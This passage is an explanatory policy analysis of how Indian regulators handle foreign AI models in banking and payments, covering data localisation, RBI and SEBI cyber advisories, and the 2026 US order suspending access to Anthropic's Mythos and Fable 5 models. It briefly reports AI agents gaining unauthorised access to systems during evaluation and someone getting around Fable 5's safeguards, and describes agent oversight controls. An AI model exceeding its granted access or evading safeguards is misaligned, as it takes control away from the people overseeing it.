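Neither power is in effect yet, because the Rules start in stages. The provisions that set up the Data Protection Board took effect in November 2025. Those on consent managers (services through which people control their permissions) follow in November 2026, and those on transfers in May 2027. Until then, firms must follow 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act, which treat financial details such as account and card numbers as sensitive. A firm may send these details abroad if the recipient protects them to the same standard and either the customer has consented or a contract with the customer makes the transfer necessary.

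### Why none of this reaches the weights

All these rules cover information about customers, transactions or a firm's business. They do not cover the weights of an ordinary hosted model, because training usually ends before any Indian bank has sent data to the developer.

One likely exception is a model that a vendor has fine-tuned for a bank, meaning that the vendor has continued training a copy of it on the bank's customer records. Models can memorise parts of their training text, and researchers have recovered such text by prompting them. A regulator could therefore reasonably treat the fine-tuned weights as a store of customer data. This would require the bank's copy, but not the original model, to stay in India.

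RBI also has a rule to protect payment operators from losing software they depend on. Since the 2024 directions, they have had to obtain the source code of critical applications they buy, or arrange escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy and releases it if the supplier fails. Business Standard reports that the November 2026 rulebook keeps this requirement "to ensure continuity of services". But the rule covers source code, and the code that runs a language model is of little use without the weights. If a payment application came to depend on Claude, its operator could have all the code in escrow and still lose the service if Anthropic withdrew it. RBI could extend escrow to weights, but the developer of a restricted model would probably refuse.

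### One payment company and an American model

A payment aggregator in Bengaluru, which collects online payments for shops, might want to use a model hosted in the United States to look for weaknesses in its systems. It would have to follow the 2018 storage direction, the 2021 outsourcing framework, the November 2026 rulebook and the general data protection rules. The outsourcing directions for banks would not apply because the company isn't a bank.

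At first the company sends only source code. RBI defines payment data as the information in a payment message, and the code that handles such messages normally contains none. The code also does not describe any person, so the data protection rules do not apply. The company should check the code before sending it, because programmers sometimes leave real account numbers in test files.

RBI's outsourcing framework may still apply. It defines outsourcing as the continuing use of an outside firm for work the operator would normally do itself. This includes IT services connected with payments. The 2024 directions require operators to have "qualified professionals" test their applications at least once a year, for instance by reviewing source code. A standing contract for AI code review therefore looks like outsourcing, though a single trial probably doesn't. If it is outsourcing, the contract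 must recognise RBI's right to inspect the vendor. A model may not count as a qualified professional, so the operator would be wise to keep its human reviewers.

So the law places the fewest restrictions on the request that should worry security officials most. The 2018 direction does not require anyone to keep the resulting list of flaws in India. NPCI would have to be more careful than our aggregator, because in 2022 the government declared NPCI's systems critical information infrastructure. That lets the government decide who may access them, though it is unclear whether giving a model a copy of the source code counts as access.

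The company then wants the model to search a month of transaction logs, in which every line is payment data, for signs of an intrusion. On the strict reading of RBI's 2019 answers, the company cannot send the logs, because the deadline for deleting foreign copies has passed for nearly all of them. On the generous reading, it can send them if the vendor deletes everything within a day, including backups and any log entries that the model repeats in its answer. The 2021 framework makes the company responsible for ensuring that the vendor does so.

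That framework also requires the company to ensure that a regulator in the country of processing does not get access to the data "simply on the ground" that the processing takes place there, and that the local courts do not gain jurisdiction over its Indian operations for the same reason. No vendor can promise how American courts will act. An American demand under the CLOUD Act also would not rest on the place of processing, so the company might meet RBI's condition while its logs remained open to an American warrant.

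Until May 2027, the company would also have to follow the 2011 rules for any account or card numbers in the logs. Given all this and the Reuters report, a cautious compliance officer would keep the logs in India and use a model that runs there, such as an open-weight model on the company's own machines or one of the Claude models later offered on Amazon's Indian servers.

Read literally, RBI's 2018 direction covers payment logs even if the company masks them before sending them to the United States. Masking replaces names, phone numbers and account numbers with random codes, and the company keeps the list that links the codes to real customers. This greatly reduces the harm from a leak, but RBI counts the time, amount and reference number as payment data in their own right and makes no exception for masked records. The company could argue that RBI wanted access to complete records and still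 has it, since the originals never left India. But the same argument would justify keeping full copies abroad, which RBI expressly ruled out for domestic payments.

The data protection law is unclear here too. The 2023 Act covers data about anyone who is identifiable from it or in relation to it, and the company can identify every customer from its list. The vendor can't do so directly, but it is surprisingly easy to single people out from payment records. In *Unique in the shopping mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues examined three months of card records for 1.1 million people, with the names removed. The place and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. The company could make this harder by giving each customer a new code for every transaction, but then the model could not detect repeated attacks on the same account.

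The safest version uses artificial logs instead of real transactions. The company can generate them in the same format as the real logs, have the American model write detection rules for them, and run those rules on the real logs in India. None of the storage rules applies to the artificial logs, because they contain no real payments. The drawback is that the detection rules will mostly catch the kinds of intrusion that someone thought to include in the artificial logs.

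## The cyber security directions that RBI and SEBI issued in 2026

In the spring of 2026, RBI and SEBI sent the firms they supervise a small set of cyber security documents, which were the closest thing India had to new AI rules at the time. The regulators told firms how to prepare for attackers who have models like Mythos and how to control the AI tools they use. RBI then issued guidance on models in general. None of these documents appears to specify where a model must run.

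| Date in 2026 | Document | Addressed to | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April | RBI's advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats | All commercial banks, including small finance banks and payments banks | Supervisory advisory |
| 5 May | SEBI's circular on AI tools such as Mythos | 19 groups of firms, including exchanges, brokers and fund managers | "Advisory" issued under statutory powers |
| 1 June | RBI's second advisory on the same subject | Payment system operators that are not banks | Supervisory advisory |
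| 24 June (draft), 3 December (final) | RBI's guidance on model risk | Banks, non-bank lenders, credit bureaus and some others, but not payment operators | Guidance |

SEBI's circular and the draft of RBI's model guidance are public, so anyone can check them for a hosting clause. The fullest public account of RBI's two advisories is KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), a clause-by-clause summary by a consultancy that helps firms comply with them. The summary may omit a condition or present a suggestion as a requirement, but KPMG is unlikely to have left out a requirement to run models in India, which would probably be the most expensive item in the advisories.

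### RBI's advisories to banks and payment companies

RBI sent the first advisory four days after the finance minister met the banks about Mythos. Six of its clauses deal with attackers who use AI, and thirteen deal with AI that firms buy, build or let their staff use.

Most of the defensive advice is ordinary good practice on a shorter timetable. Firms should patch critical and exposed systems faster, rehearse breaches, and list the components inside each program so they can tell at once whether a newly announced flaw affects them. If a bank does not apply a fix, someone has to record, approve and track the exception. This could matter a good deal at Indian banks, which are slow to patch, because someone would have to justify each delay.

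Clause 4.6, the first relevant to foreign models, lets firms use AI tools for security and IT work only through what KPMG calls "approved and controlled arrangements". It also requires controls to stop data leaking through outside tools. KPMG does not specify who must approve the arrangements, but it is most likely the bank itself. That would be a much weaker condition than the government-approved cloud that one of Moneycontrol's sources wanted. A programmer would break the clause by pasting payment code into a personal chatbot account, but probably not by sending it to a service with servers in Virginia that the bank had reviewed and contracted.

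RBI's 2018 storage direction does not protect source code or a list of unpatched flaws, but KPMG says clause 4.6 should keep security information from exposure, along with customer and financial data. Clause 5.4 adds access limits, encryption, monitoring and data loss prevention, which usually means software that scans outgoing traffic and blocks sensitive material, such as a file of account numbers. KPMG reads these protections as extending to prompts, outputs and logs.

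RBI pays particular attention to AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as opening files and running commands. Under clause 5.10, firms must treat an agent with access to their systems as a privileged identity, like an administrator's account. The agent gets only the permissions its task needs and must wait for approval at set points, and the firm logs its actions and periodically reviews its access. These limits work the same way wherever the model runs, but location does affect confidentiality. The agent, not an employee, chooses which files to read, so if its model runs abroad, the contents of those files go abroad too, and nobody can check each one first.

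Clause 5.11 requires firms to assess the risks of outside AI services and add controls where necessary. KPMG's examples of these risks are a vendor misusing sensitive data, limited audit rights and poor exit arrangements. Clause 5.7 requires firms to test changes to their AI systems, including rented ones, and to be able to reverse those changes. A bank that rents Claude can test a new version before switching to it, but can return to the old one only while Anthropic still offers it.

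Clause 5.9, on fallback and continuity, comes closest to addressing the officials' fear of a foreign cut-off. A bank whose clerks use Claude to summarise disputed payments needs a way to carry on if it loses access to Claude. KPMG doesn't mention a particular kind of fallback. For disputes, it would be enough for clerks to read the case files themselves. A bank that relied on a model to sift thousands of security alerts a day would probably need a second model, and if that one were American too, a single US order might cut off both.

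Banks and other regulated entities had until the end of June, the first deadline, to complete a gap assessment, which compares the safeguards a firm has with those it needs, and submit a dated plan for closing the gaps, Outlook Business reported. Their boards had to approve the assessment. Payment companies received their advisory on 1 June, so they had a month at most.

The advisories were less optional than their name suggests, because RBI's supervision department sent them and supervisors can later hold a bank to a dated plan. The newsletter All About Fintech (2026) nevertheless expected many firms to meet the deadline with paperwork. It recommended that boards see test results rather than test plans, and that each repair have a named person and a date. That seems right, since a bank can describe Mythos accurately in a board paper without fixing anything.

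RBI's November rulebook has since made some duties clearly binding on payment companies. They must report cyber incidents within six hours of detecting them, and developers must certify that applications are free of vulnerabilities, according to Kawale (2026), in *RBI tightens cyber oversight of non-bank payment firms amid AI vulnerabilities*. If this requirement is read literally, no developer could honestly sign such a certificate after what Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD.

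### SEBI's circular and the argument over its force

SEBI named Mythos in the subject line of its 5 May circular, *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026). It worried that such tools could find and exploit weaknesses at great speed and scale. It was also concerned about data confidentiality and the reliability of the tools' results. Because market participants depend on one another, a break-in at one could spread to others.

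To coordinate the response, SEBI set up a task force called cyber-suraksha.ai (*suraksha* is Hindi for security). Its members come from the exchanges, depositories, clearing houses, larger regulated firms and other interested parties. They are to work out a common strategy, share threat intelligence, report serious incidents quickly and review the security of outside software suppliers. The supplier reviews may be the most useful part, because brokers can buy ready-made software from vendors on an exchange's approved list, and one flaw in such a product would expose every broker that uses it.

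The ten-point annex to SEBI's circular came out of the task force's consultation with the exchanges and other central institutions. Firms must install the latest patches immediately. Where no patch exists, they can consider virtual patching, which blocks the traffic an attacker would use without changing the flawed program. They must also press their vendors for timely fixes, and the exchanges and depositories must direct approved vendors to assess the risk from AI tools that find flaws.

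SEBI also wants firms to examine all security alerts properly, including low-priority ones. Low-priority alerts matter because Mythos Preview can chain minor flaws together. Eligible firms must promptly join a shared monitoring centre that India's two main stock exchanges, NSE and BSE, run around the clock.

Two of the ten points are in tension. Firms must patch immediately, but they must also document, analyse and rigorously test every change to their systems, "including minor changes". A broker with a small IT team can't do both quickly. Virtual patching gives firms some extra time, and SEBI was probably right to keep the testing requirement, because a bad patch can stop trading just as an attack can.

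Lawyers disagree about how binding the circular is. Dalvi (2026), in *Fortifying the Digital Frontier*, argues that it is "not merely advisory", because SEBI issued it under section 11(1) of the SEBI Act, and warns of enforcement against firms that ignore it. Finsec Law Advisors (2026), in *SEBI Advisory on AI-Driven Vulnerabilities*, calls the circular "a refresher" of duties that firms already have under SEBI's general cyber security framework, and says it is unclear how SEBI will treat the subject in inspections.

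Where the advisory repeats an existing duty, SEBI can already punish a firm for neglecting it. The disagreement therefore matters only for the additions, such as the vendors' AI assessments and the long-term plan that every firm must now prepare for using AI in its defences. Section 11(1) doesn't settle whether those are binding, because it is a general power to protect investors and regulate the market, and SEBI's wording varies. Exchanges "shall direct" their vendors to assess the risk, but firms "may" include AI models among their risk scenarios.

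SEBI's *Cyber Suraksha* portal lists the document under "Advisories" and the 2023 cloud framework under "Circulars", which suggests that the document is less binding. Dalvi also describes how NCCL, a commodity clearing house, forwarded the advisory to its members two days later and asked them to take note of it. A firm that ignored a "shall" would still be taking a real risk, but SEBI seems very unlikely to fine a firm for ignoring a "may".

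Although SEBI did not mention local hosting of AI, its circular and its cloud framework together come close to requiring it for securities firms. SEBI told firms to read the circular together with its other applicable circulars, including the cloud framework, which requires data to be stored and processed in India. The framework covers information about the firm itself, which surely includes a list of a broker's unpatched flaws. So a broker that follows SEBI's advice to test its systems with AI, and rents the model as a cloud service, probably has to use one that runs in India.

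### Telecom operators and CERT-In's later warnings

The government dealt with telecom operators through meetings. In May the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, called companies and academics to an unscheduled meeting on the threat from models like Mythos. Operators were to bring a plan of action to the next meeting, according to Telecom Live's *AI models raise telecom cyber threat concerns in India*. The telecom department also asked them to assess their risk and readiness. A request has less legal weight than a circular, but operators have good reason to cooperate because they depend on the department for their licences.

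The talks were still going on six months later. Business Standard's *Telecom ministry, carriers working on preventing AI-led cyber attacks* (2026) reported three to four rounds with operators and infrastructure providers by 6 November. By then the immediate worry had shifted from Mythos towards AI agents. *Jio, Airtel, Vi Asked To Strengthen Cyber Defence* (Aulakh, 2026) reported that CERT-In had issued several advisories about agents going rogue and attackers using open-source agent tools.

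Two CERT-In advisories appear on SEBI's portal. One, dated 16 October, is about agents that gained unauthorised access to systems during evaluation, and about the use of open-source agent tools against Indian targets. The other, dated 5 November, warns financial firms of escalating AI-driven attacks by a group that CERT-In calls "Crafty Falcon". Anyone can run open-source tools on their own machines, so a rule about where Claude runs would not stop the misuse of those tools.

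CERT-In was also running training exercises. In July a junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that 1,470 participants from 345 organisations had taken part, according to ANI's *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* (2026). The government had also issued guidelines for equipment makers on protecting against vulnerabilities as AI makes attacks faster.

### RBI's guidance on model risk

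RBI's last document of the year on this subject covers much more than cyber security. RBI released a draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), in June and issued the final version on 3 December, as EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports. The guidance has less force than RBI's directions. In the draft, RBI mostly wrote that firms "should" do things, and it gave the directions priority wherever the two conflict.

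The draft defines a model so broadly that a spreadsheet counts if a bank uses it to set loan rates. Claude would probably count when it searches a bank's code for flaws, since RBI lists defence against cyber attacks among the uses of models. The same duties apply to a model that a firm reaches through a vendor's online interface, according to *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) by DSCI, an Indian industry body for data security.

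Validation is the hardest requirement for a foreign vendor. Under the draft, a bank has to validate every outside model independently, even if the vendor supplies a certificate. Its contract with the vendor should provide enough technical documentation to do this, and audit rights for both the bank and RBI. Anthropic is unlikely to explain Mythos in detail to every bank that wants to use it. If a vendor discloses too little, the draft says the bank should identify the resulting risks and contain them, for instance by limiting what it uses the model for. Such a vendor may lose some business, but the draft does not bar it. Running the model in Mumbai would make little difference, since Anthropic can keep the model's design and training private wherever it runs.

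Under the draft, banks should also take into account dependence on a small number of AI providers and updates that change how a model behaves, and plan for a model becoming unavailable. Local hosting again does little to reduce these risks. If a bank uses Claude for everything, an unwelcome update from Anthropic affects it just as much when the model is hosted in India. A second vendor would reduce the dependence, and an open-weight model would let the bank decide when to change versions.

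Firms remain accountable for outside models under the final guidance and should still validate them independently, according to EconoTimes. EconoTimes mentions no hosting requirement. RBI said further AI-specific requirements may follow but gave no timetable.

The guidance does not cover payment operators, so it does not apply to NPCI, which runs UPI. This is a curious gap, since much of the alarm about Mythos concerned UPI. NPCI must follow the November rulebook, and the June advisory was addressed to operators like it, but the requirement to independently validate an outside model comes from the guidance.

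### How vendor and data duties can favour local hosting

If a bank's risk committee were offered the same model at the same price, hosted in either Oregon or Mumbai, nothing in RBI's 2026 documents would rule out Oregon. But the committee would have to assess the vendor under clause 5.11 and protect the data under clause 5.4, in addition to the country monitoring and inspection rights that RBI's outsourcing directions already require. Each of these requirements would need a legal opinion or an extra control for Oregon, while several would be easier to meet for Mumbai.

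The committee's incentives matter as much as the paperwork. Directors will face questions after any leak, but if the data leaks from Oregon rather than Mumbai, they will also have to explain to RBI why they let it leave the country. They gain little personally from choosing the foreign service, so they will tend to choose the local one even when the foreign data centre has better security. Regulators can therefore achieve nearly the same effect as a local hosting rule without writing one.

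Banks may have been thinking along these lines. Outlook Business reported that in June they were weighing data localisation among the risks of using advanced AI tools, and that firms were asking whether such tools could expose their internal architecture. The evidence is thin, since the report names no bank and gives no example of one turning down a foreign service.

Also, banks can act on the preference only if a model hosted in India is available to them. Otherwise, the same duties push a bank towards running an open-weight model on its own machines or using no AI for the work. A cautious compliance department might well choose to use no AI, which would leave the bank less prepared for the attacks that prompted the advisories.

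### Testing with AI while keeping data away from it

Both regulators want firms to use AI in their defence, and both are concerned about the data it will see. SEBI's circular told firms to look for flaws with suitable AI tools "where possible" and to plan for agents that respond to threats on their own. It also warns about data confidentiality. RBI's position is similar, although it is less clear whether firms must test with AI. All About Fintech counts AI-led testing among the RBI advisory's core obligations and points out that a firm cannot do it while keeping AI entirely outside its systems. In KPMG's summary, RBI requires breach simulations and attack exercises, and sets conditions on AI tools for firms that choose to use them, so testing with AI appears to be permitted rather than required.

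The newsletter also complains that nobody could clearly explain what happens to customer data once it reaches a public AI model. For most security testing, the code and the list of flaws are a harder problem than customer data.

A bank can reduce the exposure and still run the test. It can have the model probe its public website and apps from outside, without sharing any code. But the findings still pass through the vendor's machines, and the model will miss flaws that are visible only in the code. The bank can also give the model one program at a time, which limits what a single leak discloses, but the model will then miss flaws in how the programs interact. Or it can contract for a service that keeps no prompts, though it must then trust the vendor or pay for an audit.

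When the gap assessments fell due, RBI had not yet decided how to use Mythos, the strongest model. Its deputy governor, Swaminathan J, said in June that RBI was fully prepared for AI-related threats, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI says it is prepared for cybersecurity threats from Mythos AI*. He said RBI would work with the government and other regulators on how to use Mythos "once this opportunity opens up".

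## Indian access to Mythos and the US order that cut it off

Indian companies had been pressing for access to Mythos since April. Within ten days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, Razorpay, Pine Labs and One97 Communications, which owns the payment app Paytm, had asked to test it on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). One97's chief executive, Vijay Shekhar Sharma, described "an urgent call" to find out when Anthropic would draw up a second list of companies. Anthropic asked in return what One97 would do with the model, according to Mobile World Live's *India fintechs scramble for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

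NPCI had a stronger claim, because a flaw in the system behind UPI could affect every app that uses it. Manikandan and Gopakumar reported for Reuters on 22 April that NPCI was seeking early access together with a few banks, and hoped to find flaws in its own systems before Anthropic released the model more widely. One of their sources doubted that NPCI would get access, since Mythos ran only on tightly controlled American servers. Anthropic was also planning to give European banks access soon, so India had competition.

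By late April the government had taken up the request. *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access* (Kumar, 2026) described two sets of talks, one with the US government and one with Anthropic at its American headquarters. Nasscom, the trade body for India's IT industry, had separately asked to join Project Glasswing. That week Sitharaman said Mythos was "as big as a threat of war" to the country's digital network.

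India approached Washington even though no known US rule at the time stopped Anthropic from giving an Indian company Mythos. But Anthropic was already discussing the model's abilities with US officials when it announced it. It admitted more foreign organisations in June after several weeks of close work with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Well before Washington issued a formal order, Indian officials seem to have judged correctly that it had a say in who got access.

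India also had work it could do without anyone else's consent. *The Making of a Mythos*, a May brief from the New Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, described the restricted access as an asymmetry and recommended that India update, modernise or replace its legacy systems. That takes much longer than scanning code, but it helps against attackers whichever model they use.

### Testing for Mythos without Mythos

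The software tests that Infosys and TCS were running in late May were part of a wider exercise covering some of India's most sensitive public-facing financial and government applications, officials told Bloomberg Government. The testers probably didn't have Mythos, although officials described the work as testing how vulnerable the software was to it. Anthropic was not yet publicly known to have given any Indian organisation access, and in July the MeitY secretary, S. Krishnan, said CERT-In was making do with other models.

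Security teams can test software without Mythos because the flaws are in the software and other models can look for them too. For example, a team at Infosys could give a weaker model a copy of Finacle and the same task that Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview. Anthropic offers trusted security teams the tools it built to help Glasswing partners with this work.

The team then needs to know how much the weaker model misses. It can restore an old version of the program with, for example, 40 flaws that Infosys has since fixed, and count how many the model finds. If the model finds 30, it would miss about a quarter of flaws like these. The test probably overstates the model's ability, because somebody has already found all 40 flaws, and a stronger model would mainly help by finding flaws that nobody has found.

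To prepare for those, the team can assume that an attacker has already broken in, without first finding the flaw that would let them in. It gives its own testers control of one server and sees how far they get. If they can reach the payment database from there, the bank needs better barriers between its systems.

Weaker models are better substitutes for finding flaws than for exploiting them. In June Anthropic tested other models on a few vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). These flaws were simple, though, and Mythos Preview's lead over older models had been far larger in writing exploits. A substitute may therefore report a real flaw but fail to show that anyone can exploit it, and a busy bank would be tempted to leave it unfixed.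 CERT-In's April advice to treat every newly disclosed flaw as exploitable within hours makes sense for these findings too.

By July CERT-In had its own sandbox for such tests. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reports that Krishnan called the work there a "dry run" for the day India got Mythos, and puts the substitute models at 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. Ten days earlier, in IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), Krishnan had said that existing models could do 60 to 70% of the testing. These claims differ, because a model can carry out most of the steps in a test and still miss the worst flaws. Neither article gives a basis for the figure, so it is best read as a rough guess.

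The dry run was still worth doing because CERT-In could practise checking, disclosing and patching flaws with a weaker model. Anthropic regards these steps as the bottleneck in security work now that strong models can find so many flaws.

### Fewer than ten Indian organisations

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. India was one of the countries, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which cites the Financial Times. Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that sources told the news agency PTI that fewer than ten Indian organisations were included, both government bodies and private firms, but would not name them.

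Anthropic wanted organisations whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NPCI would easily meet that standard, and Infosys might too because so many banks run Finacle. But access for security teams at some of India's largest firms was still under discussion in August, according to an Indian Express report that Lakshmi T cites. The big IT services companies had therefore probably missed the June round, which is odd because many of the new partners were software vendors. A scan of Finacle would help every bank that uses it, whereas giving a single bank access would mostly help that bank.

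A few days after the expansion, the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, told reporters that to the best of his knowledge "access to Mythos has not yet been given". At the same press conference, his deputy, Swaminathan J, said that India was part of the project and that select companies and financial firms had access, but that details were still awaited. Both remarks are in The Economic Times' *RBI says it is fully prepared for Anthropic's frontier AI model Mythos*.

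The statements may be compatible. Anthropic required each new organisation to meet its security requirements before getting access, so an Indian firm could have been selected but not yet have access. PTI's sources may have meant only that Anthropic had selected the firms. Anthropic was also choosing organisations individually and keeping the Indian names private, so it may not have told the RBI which ones it had chosen.

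Later evidence mostly supports the governor. On 3 July Krishnan was still talking to American officials about getting India into Glasswing. CERT-In, the national cyber security agency, did not get Mythos until the autumn, so any Indian government agency using it in June must have been a different one. But Lakshmi T counted government agencies among the handful of Indian organisations with access in August, and nobody has publicly named those agencies.

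### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, at 5:21 pm in Washington (almost 3 am on Saturday in India), the company received a US government order to suspend access to both for every foreign national.

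The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed the government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It thought the finding too minor to justify recalling a model used by so many people, but it complied. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

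The June order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. The order likewise depended on the user's nationality, so it covered an Indian engineer in a bank's New York office but not an American colleague in Mumbai. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

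Greenberg Traurig warned that companies also had to look for indirect use, such as an internal tool or AI agent that passes requests to a restricted model. They had to consider foreign contractors too, which is a particular problem for Indian IT firms because their staff often work inside American clients' systems. Even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 running for Americans, a client with an Indian support team would have had to block that team from every tool that used it.

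The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes how the shutdown quickly became an argument for Indian models. But most Indian users of Claude lost only a model they had been able to use for three days. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On its face, that exception also covered the older model, Mythos Preview. Lakshmi T reports that the Indian organisations in Glasswing had Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5, so any with a working login in June may have kept access through the shutdown. Nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic could have withdrawn the older model for other reasons, though the order does not seem to have required it.

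On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) calls "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the export controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

The US government lifted the order but kept a large say in who could use Mythos. Foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government on wider access for partners in the US and abroad. On 13 July Krishnan still named US export restrictions as a hurdle. Anthropic also promised designated US agencies earlier access to its most capable new models to test before release.

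### What Indian organisations can use now

IT ministry sources announced on 3 November that CERT-In now has access to Mythos, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. They said the agency would start by "slowly" routing things to the model for testing, because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". The article's summary adds that CERT-In is using limited data in an isolated environment, but none of the quoted remarks mentions such an environment. The sources did not say where the model runs or which version CERT-In has.

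Almost seven months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Epoch AI had estimated, with a wide margin of error, that the model was about that far ahead of the trend. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start, and India's cyber security agency may have joined after most of that head start was gone.

On 6 October Anthropic opened the current Mythos models to security teams at other organisations, which no longer need an invitation but must apply and pass its checks. The rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers.

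| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Time for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Target of two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems | Organisations, for up to 25 users | No target; the US government takes part |

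The published conditions don't exclude Indian applicants, so a bank in Mumbai could apply for Defense Access today. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access. Anthropic's examples of systems that might justify that tier include "interbank transfer infrastructure", which fairly describes UPI. If NPCI wanted its own team to run the most dangerous kinds of test on UPI, the US government would help review its application for Specialized Access. NPCI may not need that tier, because Anthropic says Defense Access suits most operators of critical infrastructure.

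The conditions on data are harder for Indian firms. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. The RBI's limit for payment data processed abroad is one day, so a payment company could not safely put transaction logs in a prompt. It could send source code, but Anthropic would then hold the code and the list of its flaws for 30 days. Anthropic is preparing a system that lets eligible customers store this data in cloud infrastructure they control, which could presumably be in India.

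Until that system is ready, Amazon's Bedrock cloud service offers the programme only to customers exempt from data retention. This is awkward for India because Anthropic also uses Bedrock to run ordinary Claude models inside the country.

A company that only wants to find flaws in its own code has an easier route. Since 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The customer chooses the code to scan and gets back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Customers can't give Mythos other instructions, such as asking it for an exploit. The scans cover only code that the customer owns, so a bank could scan its own mobile app, but Infosys would have to scan Finacle,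 the banking software it sells.

The gap between Mythos and Anthropic's ordinary models has also narrowed. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. The previous version of Mythos scored 78.3%. Ordinary customers will see less of this ability in Opus 5.5 because its safeguards stay on unless they join the verification programme. Even so, an Indian bank without Mythos is at much less of a disadvantage than it was in April.

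Price is also less of an obstacle. Anthropic charges at least $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, about a third of what it planned to charge for Mythos Preview.

### Whether a copy in Mumbai would have stayed on

Suppose Anthropic had agreed to the May request and an Indian bank was using Mythos 5 on Amazon's servers in Mumbai when the order arrived. The bank's staff are Indian nationals, so the order would cover them wherever the servers were. Anthropic could cut off their access from San Francisco by closing the bank's account or having Amazon withdraw the model. Amazon is also an American company and would have good reason to cooperate. The bank's security team would then lose the model, even though the servers were still running and the data was still in Mumbai.

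In the actual shutdown, Fable 5 also disappeared from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic brought it back on its own service on 1 July, it promised only to restore it on the other companies' clouds as quickly as possible. Customers who used Claude through a cloud company had no protection from the order and may have waited longer for the model to return.

The Indian government could have told Amazon's local subsidiary to keep the machines on, or seized them, but neither would necessarily have given it a working model. A careful vendor encrypts the weights on disk and decrypts them only when loading them into the memory of the chips that run the model. If the vendor or its cloud partner holds the keys abroad, the files on a seized disk are useless. The copy in memory might keep working for a while, but it would be lost when the machines restarted.

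Moving the copy to an Indian company's cloud would give India the machines but might not change the result. If Anthropic had, for instance, required the machines to fetch a new key from its server every day, the model would still have stopped by Sunday.

The shutdown lasted about 19 days, so a longer-lasting key, valid for 30 days, could have let the bank keep using the model throughout. But the order would have obliged Anthropic to cancel the key early if it could. Issuing a key it could not cancel would have meant giving up control of its most dangerous model for a month at a time. The company would be very reluctant to do that, and the US government would probably try to stop the arrangement before it began.

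The US government could later issue an order that applied only to machines in the United States, which would not affect a copy hosted in Mumbai. But exempting copies already abroad would make little sense if the aim were to keep a dangerous model away from foreigners.

### Terms that would change the answer

An Indian organisation could keep Mythos running against the wishes of Anthropic and the US government only if it had a complete copy of the weights, the keys to decrypt them, and the software and staff to run the model. It could then run the model for as long as its hardware lasted.

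The copy would still be subject to American law, because US export rules can apply to American technology after it leaves the country. The US government could not switch the model off, but it could penalise whoever kept using it. CERT-In might accept that risk in an emergency. A bank that needs access to US dollars probably wouldn't, and its lawyers might shut the model down before the US government asked. The gap of more than eleven points between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 on the test of known flaws suggests that the copy would also become outdated quickly without updates.

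Getting such a copy is the larger difficulty. Sending the weights to India would be an export, so the US government could block it. Anthropic would also be handing over a model it does not let most of its customers use. After June, neither the government nor Anthropic seems at all likely to agree.

Putting the weights in escrow with a third party in India would help if Anthropic went bankrupt or fell out with a customer. But if an order like the one in June stopped the service, releasing the weights to Indian users would give foreign nationals the access that the order forbids, and an escrow agent with any American business would probably refuse to do it.

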